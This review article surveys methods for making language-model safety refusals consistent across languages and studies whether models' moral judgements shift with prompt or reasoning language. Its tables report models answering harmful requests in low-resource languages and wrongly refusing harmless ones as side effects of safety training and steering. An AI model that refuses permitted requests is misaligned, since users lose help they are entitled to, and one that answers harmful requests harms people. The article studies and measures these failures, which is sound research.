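Training on safety examples in many languages is the best-supported way to make a model refuse more evenly across languages. Researchers can also edit a small share of the model's weights, steer its hidden states while it runs, or add a separate filter. Each approach has reduced harmful answers outside English in some tests. But some versions also make the model refuse more harmless requests or lose knowledge, and few studies measure these side effects in low-resource languages.

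### Training on examples in many languages

The most direct remedy is to add safety examples in the languages where the model fails, as in the balanced training of *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. That training set contained only harmful requests, so a model trained on it could also have learned to refuse harmless ones.

To avoid this, Neuwinger and colleagues paired harmful prompts with harmless ones in nearly the same wording and trained models on both. They first trained the models to imitate good answers, then used DPO on pairs of the models' own answers. The table shows rates before and after training, in per cent. The first two columns of figures come from a test set in 60 languages. The others are scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

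| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All three models became much safer but worse at maths. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data they mixed in partly caused the decline in maths, so better data might reduce it.

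The second stage of training reversed most of the first stage's increase in Llama's refusals of harmless prompts. Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 14.1% after the first stage, then fell to 5.3% after the second. Olmo's stayed at about seven times its original level. These rates may overstate wrongful refusals, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. On OR-Bench, a separate test of wrongful refusals, Llama's rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, though about a fifth of those prompts may be harmful.

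Adding more data doesn't help if the data is poor. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study that trained open models on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. The rate of harmful answers rose in some cases, by as much as 16.6 points, apparently because the training set included ambiguous refusals. Removing these reduced the problem. In a study of Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

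### Global and local harms

Translated English examples can miss harms that people recognise only in a particular place. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) calls a harm global if people everywhere recognise it as harmful, such as encouragement to commit suicide, and local if understanding it takes cultural or historical knowledge. One of its local examples is a question in Filipino that assumes the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not go to school.

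The researchers paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language and label each prompt as global or local. About a third of the prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The researchers then used language models to write variations of the prompts and answers to them, and trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in six of the languages. Safety examples made up 15% of the training data.

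Imitation training followed by DPO reduced harmful answers by 54.7%, and a judge preferred the trained model's answers to ordinary questions 71% of the time. Imitation training alone reduced harmful answers slightly more (56.6%). GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the results, which could favour the trained models. The researchers did check its judgements against human ones.

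Training on local harms alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, 11.6 points more than training on global harms alone. Training on global harms also reduced local ones, but by less. A developer may therefore not have to choose between reducing local harms and reducing global ones, at least in languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Russian. The experiment included no low-resource languages.

When Neuwinger and colleagues put local groups, institutions and events into translated prompts, most of the leading open models they tested gave fewer harmful answers than they did to the generic versions. But the two versions often exposed different weaknesses. Fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that either version elicited appeared with both.

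### Penalising differences between languages

Writing good answers in every language is expensive, so some methods need only translated prompts. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a term to the training objective that penalises a model for representing the same prompt differently in different languages. In outline, the objective becomes

total loss = safety loss in one language + c × inconsistency between languages

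where c sets how much consistency matters. The safety loss can come from an existing method such as DPO. The second term, as *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* describes it, makes the hidden states for different languages more collinear, which means that they lie closer to a single line.

Suppose a prompt's hidden state is (4,2) in English and (1,3) in Swahili, which gives a cosine similarity of about 0.71. If training moves the Swahili state to (2,1), the similarity becomes 1, and later layers that respond to the English direction should respond to the Swahili prompt too. But the Swahili state is only half as long as the English one, so its harmfulness score could still be too low for a refusal.

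Bu and colleagues report that their method improved safety across several models with limited effect on general abilities. *One Anchor for All* (2026) compared it with a newer method, which updates a small set of neurons shared between languages, in models that accept images as well as text. With Bu and colleagues' method, a Gemma model gave harmful answers to about 10.6% of requests in both kinds of test. With the newer method, it did so for 6.1% and 5.7%.

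*MPO* (2025) instead compares how strongly a model prefers safe answers in each language. If the model scores a safe answer 5 points above an unsafe one in English but only 1 point above it in Bengali, it is trained to close the difference of 4. The method treats the model's strongest language as the standard. *MPO* justifies this on the grounds that safety guidelines are universal, a claim that is easier to defend for global harms than for local ones.

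*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also transfers a model's safeguards from high-resource languages to others, using the model as its own teacher and no answers in the target languages. The training covered four of the ten languages tested, and the paper reports that the improvement extended to low-resource languages such as Swahili and Javanese.

### Editing a small share of the weights

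Retraining a whole model can damage abilities unrelated to safety. Weight editing is meant to avoid this by changing only the neurons that matter most for refusal. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) look for neurons that react very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They calculate a change to the weights that makes these neurons respond to a harmful prompt in Bengali, for example, as they do to the same prompt in English.

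The calculation finds the change Δ that minimises

|XΔ − D|² + γ|NΔ|² + μ|Δ|²

X contains the inputs to the neurons for harmful prompts in the other language, N contains the inputs for harmless prompts, and D is how far the neurons' responses to the harmful prompts fall short of the English ones. The first term closes the shortfall, the second keeps responses to harmless prompts the same, and the third keeps the change small. γ and μ set the balance between the three terms. This problem has an exact solution, so the method needs only a few example prompts and no gradual training.

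Suppose a neuron responds with 3 to a harmful English prompt but only 1 to its Bengali translation. The neuron's input is (1,1) for the Bengali prompt and (0,1) for a harmless one. Adding (2,0) to its weights raises its response to the Bengali prompt by 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2, which closes the gap, and leaves its response to the harmless prompt unchanged, since 0 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 0. If both inputs were (1,1), any change to the weights would affect both responses equally. The method therefore can't help where the model doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

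Liang and colleagues tested the edit in eight languages, alone and together with MPO. These are the numbers of unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts:

| Model and language | Before | Weight edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
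| Llama 3.2 1B, Hebrew | 109 | 115 | 135 | 109 |

The edit helped in most cases but made both Llama models slightly less safe in Hebrew. It had little effect on Qwen 2.5 7B's other abilities, with average scores falling from 49.4% to 49.2% on a multilingual knowledge test and from 32.0% to 31.6% on multilingual maths problems. A model can do well on both tests and still refuse harmless requests, so these scores don't rule out an increase in such refusals.

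Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, train selected neurons instead of calculating an edit. They identify neurons that matter for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones, and update only the neurons they find with English prompts, which make up less than 0.6% of the model's parameters. They train on 802 harmful prompts with refusals, in English and in translation. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers to MultiJail prompts in Bengali fell from 65.7% to 6.0%. When they left Bengali out of the training, the rate still fell to between 12% and 16% on two tests.

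Ordinary training, which updates all parameters, reduced Gemma 2 9B's knowledge score from 79.0% to 12.9%, while updating only the safety neurons left it at 79.4%. A score of 12.9% is worse than guessing on four-option questions, so the fully trained model may have stopped giving usable answers rather than forgotten the facts. In Qwen3 8B, full training lowered the score by only about five points.

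Choosing the right neurons seems to matter less than the paper suggests, at least in some models. When Zhang and colleagues trained randomly chosen neurons in Llama, the average rate of harmful answers on AdvBench-x fell from 30.2% to 5.2%. Training the same number of selected neurons reduced it to 0.2%. Most of the improvement in Llama therefore came from the data or the training itself. In Qwen3, training random neurons reduced the rate only from 15.6% to 9.6%, while training the selected ones reduced it to 1.1%.

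Training on English data alone lowered the rate to 7.2% in Llama but raised it from 7.8% to 42.9% in Gemma. The Gemma result conflicts with the experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which English-only training of selected parameters made Gemma safer, and neither paper explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues claim that the trained model still answers harmless requests, but they support this with examples and give no refusal rate. A rate would be useful because every safety example in the training data ended in a refusal.

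### Steering the model as it runs

The steering method of Aziz and colleagues follows from their diagnosis that the signal of harm in low-resource languages is often recognisable but too weak to trigger a refusal. It leaves the weights alone and works in four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction in each of ten high-resource languages, and describe each prompt by ten numbers that capture its position along these directions.
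2. Train a classifier on those numbers, using high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
3. If the classifier flags a prompt, add the harmfulness direction to its hidden states at one layer.
4. Otherwise, remove the direction at that layer.

The strength of the addition is the score that a quarter of harmful prompts in high-resource languages exceed, minus the score that a quarter of harmless prompts in those languages fall below. If these are 12 and 2, the strength is 10. A flagged Khmer prompt with a score of 3 then moves to 13, well within the range that normally leads to a refusal. If the classifier doesn't flag the prompt, its score becomes 0.

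Aziz and colleagues judge the method by the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless refusal rate, so a model gains nothing by refusing everything. They compared it with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, after giving all three the same data. These are the averages over the six low-resource languages, in percentage points:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
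|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| CAST | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| New method, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| New method, with target-language examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

CAST scored about the same as no steering, so the new method leads both by a similar margin. AdaSteer did so badly because it refused 52.8% of harmless requests. It averaged about 29 points with its developers' original data, so the shared data seems to have suited it poorly. The target-language examples mattered most for Llama, which did worse with steering than without it when the classifier had data only from high-resource languages.

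With these examples, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose more in some languages. Qwen's rate went from 11.6% to 25.6% in Sinhala and from 39.8% to 48.6% in Yoruba. The increase could also be larger for harmless requests that sound dangerous, which Balani and Panda's classifier could hardly tell from harmful ones in Amharic.

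Knowledge scores barely changed, but this is weak evidence that steering preserves knowledge. Before steering, Qwen scored between 26% and 28% in the four languages tested, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its scores had little room to fall. The method slowed the models by at most 2.2%. It needs access to hidden states, so a developer could use it but an ordinary customer of a commercial model could not.

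*Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a safety prompt made of numbers rather than words. The training penalises answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and representing the same request differently across languages.

### Filters outside the model

A separate filter leaves the main model's fluency and knowledge intact, though it can block harmless requests. The filter PolyGuard supports 17 languages, but not the six low-resource languages in PolyRefuse.

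Filters seem to work better when their training data reflects local usage. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several examples. CultureGuard, trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, outperformed filters trained on translated English data and also worked in languages it wasn't trained on. SEALGuard, built for nine Southeast Asian languages, blocked harmful prompts 48% more successfully than the English-focused LlamaGuard. LionGuard 2, which covers Singapore's mixture of languages, beat commercial filters across 17 tests, but simple translations of training data made it worse.

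For languages without such data, translation may still be the best option. Lemofouet and colleagues review a study of toxic language in which translating text into English and then classifying it worked better than a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. But translation adds time and can lose the detail that makes a request harmful. Missing local harms is a particular risk, because an English filter may not recognise a local insult even when the translation is accurate.

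### The cost to cultural knowledge

Making a model behave more consistently across languages can also make it give the same answer where the right answer depends on the place. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) measured this with two multiple-choice tests. Global MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, where the right answer should be the same in every language. BLEND covers everyday cultural knowledge, and they removed phrases such as "in Greece" from its questions so that the model had to infer the country from the language. For example, a question about the emergency number should get different answers in Greek and Korean.

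Four methods for bringing languages closer together were tested on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. All four raised the model's average score on Global MMLU and lowered it on BLEND. Cross-Lingual Optimization, which uses a form of DPO that rewards a model for answering in the language of the question, raised the Global MMLU score by 1.9 percentage points and lowered the BLEND score by 3.4. Training on translated instructions and answers raised the Global MMLU score by only 0.9 points but lowered the BLEND score the least.

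The model retained some of this knowledge. Han and colleagues computed a steering direction by comparing questions that named a country with the same questions without the name. Adding this direction to the model trained on translated instructions raised its BLEND score from 46.9% to 48.1%. It worked best in later layers, while steering towards English helped most in the middle layers, so the researchers could combine the two. But the models that had moved furthest towards a common representation recovered less, and some of the loss remained.

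A model could score lower on BLEND and still be more useful if it asked where the user lived instead of guessing the country from the language. The test treats answers about Spain as correct when the question is in Spanish, but those answers would be wrong for someone in Mexico. The results are more worrying where the model switched to an American or British answer, which it did more often after training.

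None of the four methods was safety training, so the figures don't show what would be lost with a safety remedy. But Bu and colleagues' consistency term also brings languages closer together, and Liang and colleagues' edit uses English responses as its target. General knowledge and maths tests wouldn't reveal a loss of local knowledge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that relying on English safety neurons could impose the norms of English-speaking cultures on others.

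### Which remedies have reached low-resource languages

Researchers have tested only some of these remedies in languages with very little text. Aziz and colleagues tested theirs in the six low-resource languages in PolyRefuse. Neuwinger and colleagues' training also covered many low-resource languages, but it made Olmo less safe in Amharic. The weight-editing studies used languages such as Bengali, Hebrew, Thai and Nepali, so their results are weak evidence for Amharic or Yoruba.

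Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the available methods have had little validation in African languages, and expect only marginal gains until pretraining covers these languages better. However, one study in their review found that training a model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the training data is harmless. Developers would therefore need to repeat their safety tests after adding a language.

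Developers disclose little about which remedies they use. Researchers at Cohere used one of the company's models for the work on global and local harms, but that doesn't show how Cohere trains its products. The Frontier Model Forum says that safety training rarely happens outside English, which suggests that even the simplest remedy, adding examples in other languages, is far from standard.

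## Do models express the same values in every language?

In different languages, models often judge the same moral dilemma differently and take different steps towards the same goal when using tools. The best evidence on moral judgement, which covers only English and Chinese, suggests that language affects how severely a model judges more than it affects what the model considers important. Some of the differences come from translation, chance or the exact wording of a question.

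Refusal tests use requests that developers have already decided the model should decline. Most moral and political questions have no agreed answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with each other or with people's answers. Many of these comparisons use languages that the models handle fairly well, so poor comprehension is a less likely explanation for differences between languages than it is for refusal results in Amharic or Yoruba.

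### Earlier tests with moral dilemmas

Several early tests used trolley problems, in which someone has to decide who lives and who dies. Researchers could compare models' choices with about 40 million human decisions already collected by an online experiment called the Moral Machine. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages. Most of them didn't match human preferences closely, but the match was about as good in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The models may still have made different choices in different languages, because a model can be equally far from human opinion in two languages but in opposite directions.

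*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used the Moral Machine to test whether a model shares the preferences of people who speak the language of the prompt. The paper also defines a model as inconsistent if its preferences differ between languages. These standards can conflict, because a model that matched Japanese speakers in Japanese and French speakers in French would be inconsistent wherever the two groups disagree.

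*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compared models' answers across paraphrases, related questions and answer formats, as well as translations. These comparisons matter because a difference between English and Japanese answers is weak evidence of a language effect if answers to two English versions of the question differ just as much.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also had models explain their decisions and scored each sentence of the explanations for moral vocabulary. This vocabulary appeared throughout, but the weight of different moral values varied between languages. Some of these differences could come from the scoring, which used a separate dictionary for each language. A written explanation also doesn't necessarily reveal what caused the decision.

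### Separating the question from the reasoning

A model that gives one verdict in English and another in Chinese may be responding to the language of the dilemma or to the language it reasons in. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and ordinary tests change both languages at once. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) changed them separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. Nine models judged 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese test. They judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of input and reasoning language.

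The table shows how often one of them, Ernie 4.5 from the Chinese company Baidu, judged that the author of a Reddit post had acted wrongly, in per cent:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Post in English | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Post in Chinese | 57.4 | 30.9 |

An ordinary test would cover only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowered the rate by 21.2 points for English posts and 26.5 points for Chinese ones. Translating the posts changed the rate by only 2.5 or 2.8 points, depending on the reasoning language.

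Ernie is an extreme case. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report that changing the reasoning language shifted the rate by an average of 7.2 points on the Reddit posts, compared with 3.5 points for the language of the post. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were similar (6.9 and 3.3). However, the rates they list for individual models imply different averages, 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit posts and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese dilemmas. The reasoning language still has the larger effect, but the ratio is only roughly two to one.

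These are also net changes. If a model changes ten verdicts from "wrong" to "not wrong" and ten the other way, its overall rate stays the same. Translating the Reddit posts changed an average of 18.3% of verdicts in one direction or the other, and switching the reasoning language changed 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%. So the language of the dilemma changes at least as many verdicts as the reasoning language does, but those changes largely cancel out, while reasoning in Chinese tends to make models more lenient.

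For four of the nine models, the reasoning language and the dilemma's language had similar effects on verdicts about the Reddit posts, but the dilemma's language had the larger effect on the Chinese dilemmas. An ordinary test would miss this because it uses the same language for both the dilemma and the reasoning. The count of four depends partly on the cutoff Li and colleagues chose. They divided the number of verdicts that changed with the reasoning language by the number that changed with the dilemma's language, and called a model balanced if the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2. From the Reddit posts to the Chinese dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4's ratio fell clearly, from 1.00 to 0.59, but GLM-4.6's fell only from 0.84 to 0.73.

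Translation quality probably isn't the main cause of the reasoning-language effect. With Chinese posts from Google Translate, the average shifts were 7.8 points for the reasoning language and 3.4 for the language of the post. Failure to follow the language instructions may explain more of the effect, since some models often reasoned in Chinese about Chinese dilemmas even when instructed to use English. In the six models that nearly always followed the instructions, the shifts were 5.2 and 3.5 points, respectively.

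The instructions also told each model that it was a native speaker of the reasoning language, which could have encouraged it to play the role of a Chinese person. In a small test with 30 dilemmas, Li and colleagues asked three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by only 12% to 33%, so role play probably doesn't explain all of the changes.

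### Different values or different severity?

A more lenient model may have changed its priorities, or it may weigh the same considerations but need more to call someone wrong. To find out, Li and colleagues had five language models score how prominent considerations such as harm, loyalty and equality were in each dilemma. They then fitted an equation to each model's verdicts in each combination of languages:

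log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

P is the probability that the model judges the author to be in the wrong, and each x is the score for one consideration. The first coefficient, b₀, is the model's general severity, and each other b is the weight the model gives to the corresponding consideration. If every x is 0 and b₀ falls from 0 to −1, P falls from 50% to 27%, even though the weights stay the same.

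The considerations kept nearly the same order of importance in every combination of languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The reasoning language mainly changed b₀. Li and colleagues conclude that the models kept their priorities and changed how harshly they applied them. This is encouraging evidence for stable values, but it describes averages over many dilemmas in two high-resource languages and doesn't explain why a particular verdict changed.

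One of the study's examples suggests another explanation. The administrator of a discussion platform deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. In English, a model judged this wrong because it suppressed differing views. In Chinese, it found nothing wrong and referred to how China manages social media. The dilemma doesn't say where the platform is, so the model may have assumed a different country in each language and applied similar values to different facts.

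*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) offers some support for this idea. Moral ratings in nine languages differed most when a dilemma hinted at institutional problems but left the facts unclear. When the dilemma stated outright that an institution had failed, the ratings differed no more than they did on purely personal dilemmas. However, the differences didn't simply follow the quality of institutions where each language is spoken. Ratings were most permissive in Hindi, although it didn't have the lowest score on the corruption index used for comparison.

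### One dilemma in six languages

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested models in more languages with a set of dilemmas called C-Voices. The set covers the twelve "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, including harmony, equality, rule of law and patriotism. They took topics from the newspaper *People's Daily* and used a language model to write dilemmas in which one option upholds a value and the other sacrifices it. Reviewers kept 14,400 of them. Translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, proofread by language students, bring the total to 86,400.

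Four open models rated how closely the option that upholds the value resembled what they would do. These are their average ratings in four of the languages, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

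Mistral's ratings vary by 28 points across languages, while those of the other models vary by 4 to 7. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to build resorts that would help the economy but could damage wildlife habitats. On the original scale of 0 to 4, Mistral rated building them 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. It put the environment first in its Chinese explanation and stressed economic growth and the freedom of local governments in its Russian one. Xu and colleagues chose this example from the model most sensitive to language, so it isn't typical.

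When Qwen3 8B had to choose between the two options instead of rating one, language made almost no difference on average. Its probability of choosing the option that upholds the value was between 61.7% and 62.7% in all four languages. Its choices on individual dilemmas could still differ between languages. The option upholding the value also always came first, so a general preference for first options could have made the averages similar.

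Some of the variation in ratings may come from how the models use the scale. In the Japanese prompt printed in the paper, the labels for scores 2 and 3 both include the phrase "somewhat similar", so a difference between a 2 and a 3 in Japanese may mean little.

Xu and colleagues also looked for the values in the models' hidden states. They computed a direction for each value as they had for harmfulness, but from options that uphold the value and options that sacrifice it. Adding directions from the Chinese dilemmas raised the ratings in all five other languages they tested. The models therefore seem to use some of the same representation for these ratings across languages, even where the ratings differ.

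It is less clear that the directions represent specific values such as patriotism. Many of the conflicting options favour short-term or personal gain, so the directions could largely separate selfish choices from unselfish ones. A direction that simply made a model more agreeable would also raise the ratings, since the rated option always upheld the value. Steering also made open-ended answers less harmful on a separate test, which is some evidence against the agreeableness explanation, but that test was only in Chinese.

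### Do agents take the same steps?

Models increasingly work as agents, which complete a task in several steps using tools such as search. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) tested whether agents choose the same sequence of tools for the same task in different languages. They gave eight models five tools (Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish) and matching tasks in up to 41 languages. The tools didn't run, so the results show which steps the models chose but not what those steps would have achieved.

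The similarity of two sequences is twice the number of matching steps divided by the total number of steps in both. If an agent takes two steps in English (search, finish) and three in Hindi (translate, search, finish), two steps match and the similarity is 2 × 2 / 5 = 0.8.

Agents can also vary their steps when they repeat a task in the same language, so Mukherjee and colleagues ran each task twice. In four larger models with random sampling turned off, the average similarity was 0.84 between two runs in the same language and 0.61 between different languages. In each model, the similarity between languages was 71% to 73% of the similarity within a language. Turning sampling on made the models less consistent within a language but hardly changed the similarity between languages, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

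The 71% to 73% range overstates the agents' consistency. Because there are only five tools, even sequences from unrelated tasks have an average similarity of about 0.56. Correcting for this overlap reduces the percentages about fivefold.

The agents relied heavily on English. Their visible reasoning was about 99% plain Latin characters even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil script, and Translate was the most common tool in all five sets of tasks adapted from existing tests. Similarly, the logit lens shows English words in middle layers, although the two patterns may have different causes.

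Asking the agents to reason in the language of the task had almost no effect. On tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma 3 27B used a non-Latin script in its reasoning in 0.79% of runs, and Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, did so in 0.08%. By contrast, the nine models that Li and colleagues tested in all four combinations of languages almost always reasoned in Chinese about English dilemmas when asked, although two other models could not reason in Chinese even when told to. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that increased native-language reasoning on moral questions by an average of 62 points in three small models.

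In other studies, models may hide the effect of the prompt's language by reasoning in English. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored countries' political histories, and translating the prompts hardly changed the scores. But the models often reasoned in English even when the prompt was in another language. The scores might have changed more if the models had reasoned in the language of the prompt.

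### Why removing translation seemed to help

Mukherjee and colleagues removed the Translate tool from four models to test whether translation makes agents more consistent. Similarity between languages rose by 0.02 to 0.06 in every model, but this may not reflect greater consistency, because the sequences also became shorter. In Llama 4 Maverick, the average length fell from 4.1 steps to 3.1.

Short sequences look alike more easily. Suppose two sequences both end in Finish and have nothing else in common. Their similarity is 0.2 if each has five steps, 0.5 if each has two, and 1 if each consists of Finish alone. Removing a tool can therefore raise the average similarity even if the agents agree less about what to do. These invented figures show how:

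| Pairs of sequences | Similarity before | Similarity after | Share of pairs before | Share of pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.80 | 0.77 | 50% | 80% |
| Long | 0.60 | 0.56 | 50% | 20% |
| All | 0.70 | 0.73 | 100% | 100% |

Similarity falls for both short and long sequences, but the overall average rises because more of the sequences are short. If half the pairs were still long after the removal, the average would be about 0.67, which is lower than before.

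Mukherjee and colleagues corrected for this by giving the two conditions the same mixture of sequence lengths. Similarity then fell on four of the six sets of tasks in Gemma, Llama 4 and Qwen3, the three models that translated most often. In Sarvam-M, which translated least, it fell on only one. The evidence is strongest for Gemma. For Llama 4 and Qwen3, the overall average fell with the original mixture of lengths but rose with the mixture after removal.

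An agent can take different steps in different languages without having different values. One that translates a Hindi question before answering it may have the same aim as it does in English, and these tasks involved skills such as reading and arithmetic, not moral choices. The steps still matter for safety, because a safeguard tested only on an agent's English steps may not cover the steps it takes in Hindi.

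### How much comes from wording, translation and chance?

Differences between languages can be small compared with differences between prompts in one language. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model argued for a position, argued against it and wrote neutrally, and the researchers measured where its neutral passages fell between its arguments for and against. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model.

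But differences between models, languages and topics accounted for only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. This share stayed the same with random sampling turned off, so it came mainly from differences between the prompts. The prompts differed in genre and focus as well as phrasing, so the 88% probably overstates the effect of rewording alone.

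The 11 models also shifted in similar ways from one language to another. One possible reason is that they absorbed similar opinions from similar training text. But they also all received the same translated prompts, so an awkward translation could have moved them all in the same direction. Amayuelas and colleagues found no match with cultural values beyond chance.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested these explanations more directly. It gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. It repeated each question four times and also tried independent translations, paraphrases and a different questionnaire. The models' answers still differed between languages, but the size of a difference, and sometimes its direction, depended on the wording. A finding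 that a model leans further left in Spanish than in English may therefore hold for only one version of the questions.

The main studies differ in which of these explanations they test:

| Study | Second translation | Check for random variation | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No, single runs without sampling | No |
| Xu and colleagues | No | No, one random seed | No |
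| Mukherjee and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Li and colleagues treat a single run as enough because they turned random sampling off. The agent results cast some doubt on this, since those models didn't fully repeat the same steps even without sampling. So some of the verdicts that changed between English and Chinese might also have changed on a second run in English.

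Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the people who speak that language. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), models predicted how people in different societies would rate everyday behaviour. Prompts in the local languages of 16 societies made the predictions slightly more accurate, but every model still predicted less variation between societies than a survey of real people had found.

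Some tests find hardly any difference between languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, who gave six models 239 statements from voting-advice tools in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian. Few answers differed significantly between languages. Weeber and colleagues also trained models on English data alone to favour particular political opinions, and the models' answers shifted almost equally in all five languages. English training can therefore change both the refusals and the opinions a model expresses in other languages, at least in Western European languages with plenty of training text.

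## What would count as a set of values independent of language?

A model's values would be independent of language if it recognised the same morally relevant facts, gave them the same weight and acted the same way in every language. It could still give people different advice, because a fact such as where someone lives can change the right answer. A model could meet this standard even if it had learned its values mostly from English text.

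### Four conditions

Suppose a woman's father is dying. The doctor has told her the diagnosis but hasn't told him. He keeps asking her what is wrong, and her brothers want to spare him the truth. She asks a model to write a letter in the doctor's name saying that her father will recover. She could make the request in English or in Yoruba.

The model first has to represent the relevant facts the same way in both languages: the father wants to know, the letter would deceive him, and signing it as the doctor would be forgery. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) points out that detecting whether a text concerns morality is a weak test. A better test is whether the model distinguishes moral concepts such as care and fairness and represents how they relate. If these concepts all lay along a single direction in Yoruba, the model could detect that the request was morally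 sensitive without representing the deception.

The model may act differently in two languages even if its representation is the same in both. It might represent the deception in both English and Yoruba but refuse to write the letter only when asked in English, because its safety training never connected such requests in Yoruba to a refusal.

The model could also take the same action for different reasons. Suppose it adds up the weights of the considerations against a request and declines if the total is at least 2:

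| Language | Weight of deceiving the father | Weight of the forgery | Total for the doctor's letter | Total for a false message in her own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The model declines in both English and Yoruba to write the doctor's letter. But if the woman asks for a message in her own name with the same false news, the model declines in English and writes the message in Yoruba. Researchers could detect this difference by changing one fact in the request at a time, but not by comparing refusals of the original request.

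Equal weights don't guarantee equal actions either, so the two need separate tests. If the weights were 3 and 1 in both languages but the threshold for declining were 2 in English and 5 in Yoruba, the model would decline the doctor's letter only in English. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the reasoning language changed the severity of a model's moral verdicts more than it changed the model's priorities.

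The last condition is that the values don't merely reproduce the norms of English-language sources. In every language, a model might rank the father's right to know above his family's wish to protect him, only because English writing on medical ethics tends to do so. In some communities, families expect to hear a serious diagnosis first, and some patients prefer this. If the model's answers never took that preference into account, they would be consistent across languages but parochial. Agreeing with English sources isn't a failure in itself, because a norm that is common in English can also be well justified.

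A model would have a set of values independent of language if its languages shared representations, weights and actions, wherever the values came from. These would only need to match about as closely across languages as they do within one.

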